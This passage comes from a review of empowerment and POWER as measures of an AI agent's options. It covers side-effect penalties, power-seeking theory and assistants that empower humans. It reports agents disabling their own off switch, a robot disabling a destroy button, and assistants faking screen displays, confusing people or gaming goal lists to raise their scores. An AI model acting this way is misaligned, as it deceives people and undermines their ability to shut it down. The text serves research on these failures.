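Neither method accounts for stakes. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so a state in which a million houses have power counts as much as one in which a cupboard light is on. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value more and learning these weights from human feedback, which would make the penalty depend on human judgement of what matters.

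### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on agents learning to act in small grid worlds. They did not test a penalty on empowerment, so their objection to it rests on the thought experiment alone. The results for relative reachability depended heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise have eaten it |
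| The state if the agent had never acted | In a world where its task was to save a vase from the belt, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back (in the discounted version) |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent did neither |

In another world, the agent had to push a box out of its way. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, penalised every push equally, and the agent pushed the box into a corner where it was stuck for good. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

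With the last baseline in the table, an agent may have no reason to prevent delayed harm from its own earlier actions. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that must open its front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore recommend comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted. But doing nothing may be dangerous too. In the 2018 paper, they give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. A penalty based on that default would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it anyway.

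A penalty for lost options also does not discourage an agent from gaining power. An agent that acquires the button for a million houses can reach more states than before, so relative reachability does not penalise it. In one test, which used a baseline where the agent had never acted, agents penalised only for lost reachability disabled their own off switch. Agents penalised for any change in reachability left it alone, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that such penalties can also prevent improvements.

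### The same endings by different routes

Empowerment can also miss differences in the order of events. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives two kinds of counterexample, both of which assume that the agent sees the full state.

Empowerment can alternate between two values as the horizon grows, without ever settling. Suppose a guard starts in a hut and must go to either of two posts, return at the next step, and then choose again. After an odd number of steps the guard can be at either post, so empowerment is one bit. After an even number the guard is always in the hut, so empowerment is zero.

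In the other, two states have equal scores at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way. Suppose one restaurant has two set menus, soup followed by cake or salad followed by fruit. A second restaurant serves the same dishes but lets the diner combine either starter with either dessert. If the state is whatever is on the table, both restaurants offer two possible states at each course, so empowerment is one bit each time. But only the second restaurant lets a diner have soup and then fruit.

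Turner prefers a measure called POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, drawn at random, that gives every state a number. V is the highest total reward the agent can expect when it starts in state s and acts perfectly. This total discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is. E averages over the possible reward functions, and the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

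Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent in a dead end gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. With k such states, POWER is k/(k + 1).

| States the agent can choose to stay in | Empowerment | POWER |
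|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.889 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

Each doubling of the options adds one bit of empowerment but less and less POWER, because an agent with many options already has a good one for most goals.

POWER is stable in the guard's case, approaching 0.58 as γ approaches 1. It also differs between the restaurants. If the dishes have random values between 0 and 1, the best available meal is worth 1.23 on average with the set menus and 1.33 with a free choice.

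### How far trajectories answer the objection

Turner accepts that a different outcome variable could fix the problem with empowerment here. If the outcome is the whole sequence of states, empowerment is one bit for the set menus and two bits for the free choice. Belikov calls this version trajectory empowerment. For the guard, it rises by one bit with every new choice of post, or half a bit per step in the long run.

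This answers both counterexamples, but counting trajectories loses some distinctions that final states preserve. In Section 3, an agent on an open grid had up to 7.79 bits of empowerment near a pushable box it could see and 5.93 bits elsewhere. If the outcome is the whole path, empowerment already reaches its maximum of 11.61 bits without the box, so the agent has no reason to approach it. Trajectory empowerment also doesn't account for stakes, because it counts a sequence of blackouts the same as a sequence of flashes from a cupboard light.

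POWER doesn't solve the problem of stakes by itself either. With the random rewards in the table, an agent that can keep a million houses lit or dark has a POWER of 2/3, as does one that can keep a cupboard light on or off. A different distribution of rewards could make the houses matter more, but someone would have to choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can change the result completely. If the only possible goal is to be in a particular dead end, that dead end has the maximum POWER. They deal with this in their main theorems by comparing states over most distributions of rewards, and they prove that in many worlds where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. This supports a general expectation about what agents with goals will do, but a designer can't use it to identify which options are dangerous.

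Turner also discusses a case where POWER overstates what a real agent can do. A perfect player could win the lottery by buying the right ticket, but no actual player knows which ticket that is. In a formal version, one state has an enormous number of actions, of which two each lead to their own end state and all the others lead to a third. A second state has two end states that are easy to find. POWER is higher at the first state (0.75 against 0.67), and so is empowerment (1.58 bits against 1), but an agent that has not found the two rare actions would do better at the second. Turner therefore defines a version of POWER that depends on the policies an agent actually knows, as context-dependent empowerment depends on the information an agent has about the starting state (Section 5).

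### Long and short horizons

Turner also objects that n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon. With a very long horizon, all 100 cells of the maze in Section 2 get the same score, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues treat this as another form of the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" from Section 3. They suggest that all-powerful agents would need limited stand-ins before any situation seemed better than another, just as the gods in the stories of the Trojan War intervened through human fighters.

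A long horizon still identifies irreversible losses. If the maze had a pit with no way out, the pit would score zero and every cell outside it would have the same high score. The agent would avoid the pit but have no preference among the other cells.

A short horizon has the opposite weakness. An agent more than five steps from the pushable box has the same five-step score as on an empty grid. If it starts seven cells away and looks only one move ahead, no move raises its score, so it may never discover that the box would give it more control. In the maze, high-scoring cells tended to be central (Section 2). Salge and colleagues report that a similar link in the box world did not hold when the box was out of range, and they know of no general test for when it holds.

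Discounting, which POWER uses, avoids the sudden cut-off, because a box six steps away counts slightly less than one five steps away instead of not counting at all. But discounting does not remove the flattening. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move either way between two states in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells in the maze differ by no more than 0.01. In any world where the agent can always go back, its position affects its POWER less as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient.

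### Waiting where there are many options

According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), maximising empowerment in a world without noise leads an agent to the state from which it can reach the most future states in a set number of actions. Once there, the agent can't increase its empowerment any further. In the maze, an agent in a cell from which it can reach 46 cells can stay there for ever and keep its maximum of 5.52 bits.

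Using an option may lower the empowerment score. Suppose a traveller has a single-use ticket to any of eight cities and no other way to leave home. With a horizon of one journey, the traveller can end up in nine places, counting home, and so has 3.17 bits of empowerment. After the journey, the traveller has zero bits, so a maximiser would keep the ticket. Even if the ticket were about to expire, a maximiser would have no reason to use it, because staying at home and travelling would both lead to zero bits.

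The learned rewards in Section 6 do give an agent a reason to use its options, but not necessarily to go anywhere new. Belikov notes that an agent can earn a high reward in a small area with many states to switch between.

Other measures of options have the same problem if a designer uses them as goals. POWER is highest in a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and then stay there, so an agent that maximised POWER would have no reason to leave. Turner and colleagues propose POWER as a measurement, though, not as a goal. An agent with its own goal gives up options when that helps it achieve the goal. In an example from Turner's thesis, one route leads to a junction with three final destinations, and a shorter route leads directly to two of them. The junction has more POWER, 0.75 against 0.67, but for two out of three random goals the best destination is on the shorter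 route, so going through the junction would be a detour.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues studied a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. In their simplest example, the agent by default moves from one state to a second, from which it cannot return. With the extra reward, it usually does better by staying in the first state. In the sushi restaurant, the same reward led the agent to take the food from the customer, because tasks involving the sushi become impossible once someone eats it. They corrected this by counting only the tasks that would still be possible if the agent had followed the default, and proved that, in worlds without noise, this removes the incentive to interfere.

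A maximiser will also avoid a useful place if it has few exits. Salge and colleagues call this a clear reason not to use empowerment for some tasks, because the agent won't seek out a goal state with low empowerment. Suppose a robot's charger is in the most confined part of the maze, where empowerment is 3.46 bits, and its designer adds a reward for charging to the reward for empowerment. Each step at the charger gives the robot 2.06 bits less than a step in the best cell. The robot will stay only if the reward for charging outweighs that loss, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give charging relative to each bit of empowerment.

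### Empowerment as a default

Salge and colleagues' hypothesis about animals concerns behaviour "in absence of specific goals". They leave externally set tasks to conventional methods and do not present empowerment as a replacement for goals. In robotics, they value its built-in incentive to avoid getting stuck. On this view, waiting in a well-connected place and doing nothing is not a flaw in a robot that has no task yet, and the robot is more likely to be able to start when a task arrives.

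This answers the complaint about inaction well, as long as something else takes over when there is a task. How well the state where the agent waits suits the task depends on the task, and Salge and colleagues list this as an open question. The choice between two and three end states in Section 6 showed that an agent can sometimes be better prepared in a state with less empowerment.

The reply is less convincing about stakes. A designer who penalises empowerment to limit side effects, or uses it to detect a dangerous gain in power, needs a score that works while the agent is pursuing a task. Ignoring stakes can also be a problem when the agent is idle. A cleaning robot may sensibly wait between jobs in the middle of an office, but if it can reach the building's main power switch from there, the switch counts as just one more option in the score.

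## Empowering a person instead of the agent itself

The examples so far have considered the acting agent's own empowerment. An assistant could instead aim to increase another person's empowerment. The calculation then uses the channel from the person's actions to an outcome, and the assistant looks for ways to increase that channel's capacity, such as unlocking a door or moving a heavy box.

The main attraction of empowering a person is that the assistant doesn't have to guess what they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that they want door B. A robot that raises the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening door A wouldn't increase their empowerment because it is too small for them, and neither would opening door D, because it leads to the same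 place as C.

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani had proposed something similar in 2017, as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this replacement as one that doesn't depend on language. Salge and Polani's proposal combines three scores: the person's empowerment, the robot's own empowerment, and the influence of the person's actions on the robot's state. The outcome variable for the person's empowerment is the later state of the environment. Du and colleagues regard this work as conceptual and believe theirs was the first to use the idea successfully with real people.

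### Clearing a path

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant has:

reward = original reward + c × the person's empowerment

The original reward covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of each bit. The outcome variable is the final state after a fixed number of steps.

In the first experiment, a simulated person on a grid walked towards a goal, but blocks too heavy for the person to move stood in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 action sequences and counting the different final arrangements of person and blocks. The table compares this assistant with others that tried to infer the goal. It shows the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

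| Assistant | Person boxed into a corner | Person boxed in at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

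Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then stopped beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant avoided this but was slower, because it cleared space in directions the person didn't need.

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Empowerment took too long to calculate during play, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the lander's final positions over ten random simulations. Variance can be higher in situations where empowerment is lower. Two reachable spots 20 metres apart give a variance of 100 square metres and one bit of empowerment, while eight spots spaced one metre apart give a variance of 5.25 square metres and three bits. Variance also rises when random disturbances move the lander. Du and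 colleagues acknowledge that using variance assumes the noise is weak and the same everywhere.

Twenty people each played 50 games with a copilot trained with this bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. They also rated the task as easier with the first copilot (6.4 versus 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher too, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

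Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the goal, although neither could see where it was. The study therefore shows that the bonus improved a copilot that already had a task. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a stable lander in mid-air can reach many places. The person and the copilot fly the same lander, so the bonus measures how controllable the lander is, not how much of that control the person has.

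### Measuring the influence people actually have

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a different outcome variable, the state at a randomly chosen future time, with nearer times more likely. It measures the mutual information between this state and the person's current action, given the current state, and trains the assistant to maximise the discounted sum of this mutual information over time. This is effective empowerment (Section 6), so it depends on how the person actually behaves. Like EELMA, the method estimates the mutual information from the difference between two learned scores.

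On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method eventually did as well as the old one. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues then tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A simulated person, trained by imitation, prepared the dishes, and the assistant moved ingredients and plates. These are the average rewards in three kitchens:

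| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game, the assistant followed the person's lead. It waited for the person to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, instead of filling a second pot that was nearly full. No real people took part in these experiments.

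Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and success:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × the person's average reward

Here β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions, and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes a long horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and possible rewards spread evenly over the states. The guarantee applies to the average over everything people might want, so an assistant can satisfy it and still obstruct a particular person. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that chooses to have a child and so has fewer options for holidays. An assistant designed only to preserve the family's options would discourage that choice.

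An assistant trained to increase a person's effective empowerment can also gain by keeping them confused. Suppose someone always turns left at a fork because a sign there shows the way home. Their effective empowerment there is zero, as it is for any perfectly predictable agent (Section 6). If the assistant removes the sign and the person turns at random, their effective empowerment rises to one bit. Their empowerment in the original sense is one bit in both cases.

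### Whose observations count

Unlike a lone agent, an assistant may control what someone else sees. Myers and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the person and the assistant have the same view of the state. They warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might exploit its reward.

Suppose a person in a control room has eight buttons that spring back after use. One should open a distant valve, another should close it, and the other six do nothing. The valve has jammed shut, and the person can see it only on a screen that the assistant runs. The assistant can repair the valve, or it can leave it jammed and show a different picture for each button.

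| What the assistant does | Person's empowerment over the valve | Over the screen | Over the valve and screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Repairs the valve and shows its position | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Leaves the valve jammed and shows eight pictures | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

If the outcome is what the person observes, the assistant will choose the pictures. The assistant makes the same choice if the outcome also includes the valve, because the screen is part of the world too. Even if the assistant could do both, repairing the valve would add nothing to the three bits.

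If the outcome is what the assistant itself observes, the assistant could also point its camera at a record of the button presses, which would identify every action whether or not the valve worked. This is the log from Section 7, except that it records the person's actions.

If the valve were the only outcome, the assistant would repair it but would have no reason to repair a broken pressure gauge, since the person can open and close the valve without one. The person would then control the valve without knowing when to use it.

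### From reaching goals to having influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a simpler world, in which the person, the robot and any onlooker can all see the full state. The person has one of N possible goals, and the robot doesn't know which. They connect empowerment to success through a quantity they call goal revelation, which is how much an onlooker learns about the person's goal by watching what happens:

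goal revelation = I(G; ξ | s)

G is the goal, ξ is the whole sequence of states and s is the starting state. Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to states ≤ empowerment

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose no sequence of states can satisfy two goals, all N goals are equally likely, and the person reaches their goal with average probability c. An onlooker who assumes that the person wanted whatever happened will be right at least that often. A result called Fano's inequality then guarantees at least log₂ N − h(1 − c) − (1 − c) × log₂(N − 1) bits of goal revelation, if c is at least 1/N. Here h is the entropy of a coin with that probability of heads. With two goals and c = 0.9, the floor is 0.531 bits.
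2. The goal can affect the states only through the person's actions. The states therefore cannot reveal more about the goal than the directed information from actions to states.
3. Empowerment is the largest directed information that any way of acting could produce, and the person's actual behaviour is one of those ways.

Success therefore guarantees some empowerment, but the converse is false. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person stands in a hall with four rooms leading off it and wants to be in one of them. There is also a board of seven toggles, which have nothing to do with any goal. The robot can make the toggles work, which blocks the way to the rooms, or open the way to the rooms, which freezes the toggles. The person has three steps.

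If the toggles work, the person can flip one of the seven or leave them all alone at each of the three steps. That gives eight options per step and 8³ = 512 sequences, or 9 bits. If the rooms are open, the person can remain in the hall throughout or enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps and then must stay there. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

| | Toggles work | Rooms open |
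|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over the whole sequence of states | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment over the final state | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching the right room | 0% | 100% |

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore choose the useless board. Counting only final states doesn't help, since the person can leave the toggles in 64 arrangements but can end in only five places. Adding toggles or steps can make the difference arbitrarily large. The board has the same effect as the dial that distracted a lone agent in Section 7, except that here the robot raises its own score by a choice that leaves the person in the hall.

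Everyone in this example sees the world accurately and completely, so measuring control over the state instead of control over observations cannot fix the failure. Narrowing the outcome to the person's location would fix it, but the designer would have to know which part of the state matters, as in Section 7.

Myers and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with this result, because it assumes that people's possible rewards are spread over all states, including every arrangement of the toggles. Their measure, effective empowerment, also gives the right answer here, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider that line of work vulnerable to the problem. A person who wants to reach a room keeps trying the doors and never touches the toggles, so the working board adds nothing to that person's effective empowerment. But if the person gave up and started flipping toggles at random, the working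 board would again score higher.

### The scrambled interface

Goal revelation does not count the toggles, but it has a different fault. Suppose a person wants either heating or light, with equal probability. A working control panel delivers what they want nine times in ten and otherwise shows an error. An onlooker learns the goal whenever there is no error, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now suppose somebody swaps the wires and the person keeps pressing the same buttons. Asking for heating gives light, and vice versa. An onlooker who knows about the swap can still work out nine times in ten what the person wanted, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same happens with any number of goals if pursuing each goal produces the result of another. A robot that maximises goal revelation therefore has no reason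 to prefer the working panel to the scrambled one.

The swap doesn't change the person's empowerment either, because they could still produce both results. A real person would probably notice and start pressing the other button, so the swap does most harm when mistakes have serious consequences or the interface keeps changing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Siddharth Reddy and others had encountered the same problem when training assistive interfaces, where shuffling the keys didn't change the measured information. Reddy's group added a reward for commands that depend on the situation, assuming that people issue more random commands through a confusing interface.

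Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how often the measures differ in environments that weren't designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The state with the most goal revelation also had the highest floor in only 41.8%. These environments had no irrelevant toggles or swapped wires, either of which would reduce agreement.

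For systems already in use, they derive another lower bound on goal revelation from two averages in the interaction logs, which are how often people achieve their goals and how many of the possible goals each interaction satisfies. They recommend the bound for monitoring but not for training, because a system rewarded for a measurement can learn to distort it. Computing the bound requires a record of what people wanted, and anyone with that record can also check the success rate directly, which would expose a scrambled interface.

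### Harm to bystanders

Helping one person can take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards their own goals while an assistant learned to help the user. The researchers measured empowerment as a person's control over their own position three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

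They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

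The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stayed in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user's goal never appeared in that spot.

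The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects on the two kinds of assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing them brought less benefit.

These percentages don't show how much empowerment the bystanders lost, or whether they gained more in other layouts. The results also don't show what would have happened with no assistant, because the comparison is with a random assistant, which moves boxes too and may free a trapped bystander by accident.

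As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 new layouts. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Among these, the joint score increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward. The remedy requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, and somebody has to decide how much weight each person gets.

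### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that counts attainable goals instead of distinguishable outcomes. A goal g is a set of states that would satisfy the person. For each goal, the robot calculates how likely the person would be to reach it if they wanted it:

C(s, g) = 1 if the current state s already satisfies g

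C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)] otherwise

E averages over the possible next states s′, using a model of how the person would act in pursuit of that goal. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so slower success counts for less. C is zero if the episode ends without success. The person's power is then:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over a family of possible goals, and the robot doesn't need to know which one the person has. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which favours reliable success. Without the discount, two goals that a person can reach with certainty give one bit. Four goals that each succeed half the time give zero bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1.

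This measure gives the right answer for both of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples. If the goals are to be in one of the four rooms or in the hall, opening the rooms gives the person log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and the toggles give zero. Swapping the wires on the control panel leaves no chance of getting heating or light. In the control room, if the goals concern the valve, repairing it would give the person one bit and the pictures would give none.

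Because the formula uses a model of the person's behaviour, it can also allow for human mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who becomes less likely to pick what they want from a menu as the menu gets longer. The next table applies their model, with ζ = 2, to someone who picks correctly from two options 88% of the time.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Empowerment | Power |
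|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 bits | 0.65 bits |

An assistant that maximises empowerment would make the menu as long as possible, while one that maximises power would stop at about six options. By the same logic, the power-maximising assistant has a reason to ask for confirmation. In an example where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, it asks once before acting.

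To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that protects whoever has least:

combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

This sum is over people, and ξ sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. Suppose two people have one bit each, and an assistant could raise one to ten bits by reducing the other to zero. Adding their scores, as Yang and colleagues did with empowerment, would give an improvement from 2 to 10. With ξ = 1, the formula gives a slight decrease instead. With ξ = 3, taking one person's last bit outweighs any gain for up to seven other people.

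The measure also has less welcome effects. In another of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, the robot controls whether people can use a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to press it or depend too much on the robot. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make them cooperate less well, and they suggest a penalty for this. These results are all theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests of the measure to later work.

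### Choosing the family of goals

The formula requires a list of possible goals. The only condition is that every state must satisfy at least one of them, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the goals. Suppose an assistant can provide either a tea machine or a doctor. If the list has 16 goals for different kinds of tea and one goal for seeing a doctor, the tea machine makes 16 goals attainable and the doctor makes one. The formula treats all goals alike, so it doesn't account for how much each goal matters. Empowerment had the same problem with the power button in Section 8. Turner's POWER depends in a similar way on the chosen distribution of rewards.

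Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals can lead to "misspecification and manipulation", because a list may divide some goals more finely than others or define some much more broadly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, warned that training might produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world. The 2026 paper extends this warning to the set of goals. A robot that can influence the list could raise its score without helping anyone by adding goals that people can already reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues agree that a robot maximising this measure can game the choice of goals.

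One of Heitzig and Potham's answers is to make every possible state a goal, which removes the need to choose goals. But each arrangement of the toggles is then a goal too. Without the discount, the board gives the person 6 bits over three steps and the open rooms give 2.32, the same as with empowerment over the final state. The measure avoids the toggle problem only if the list of goals leaves out those that nobody has.

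Heitzig and Potham also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updating the weights as the assistant learns. The toggles would then get little weight, but the assistant would again have to work out what the person wants.
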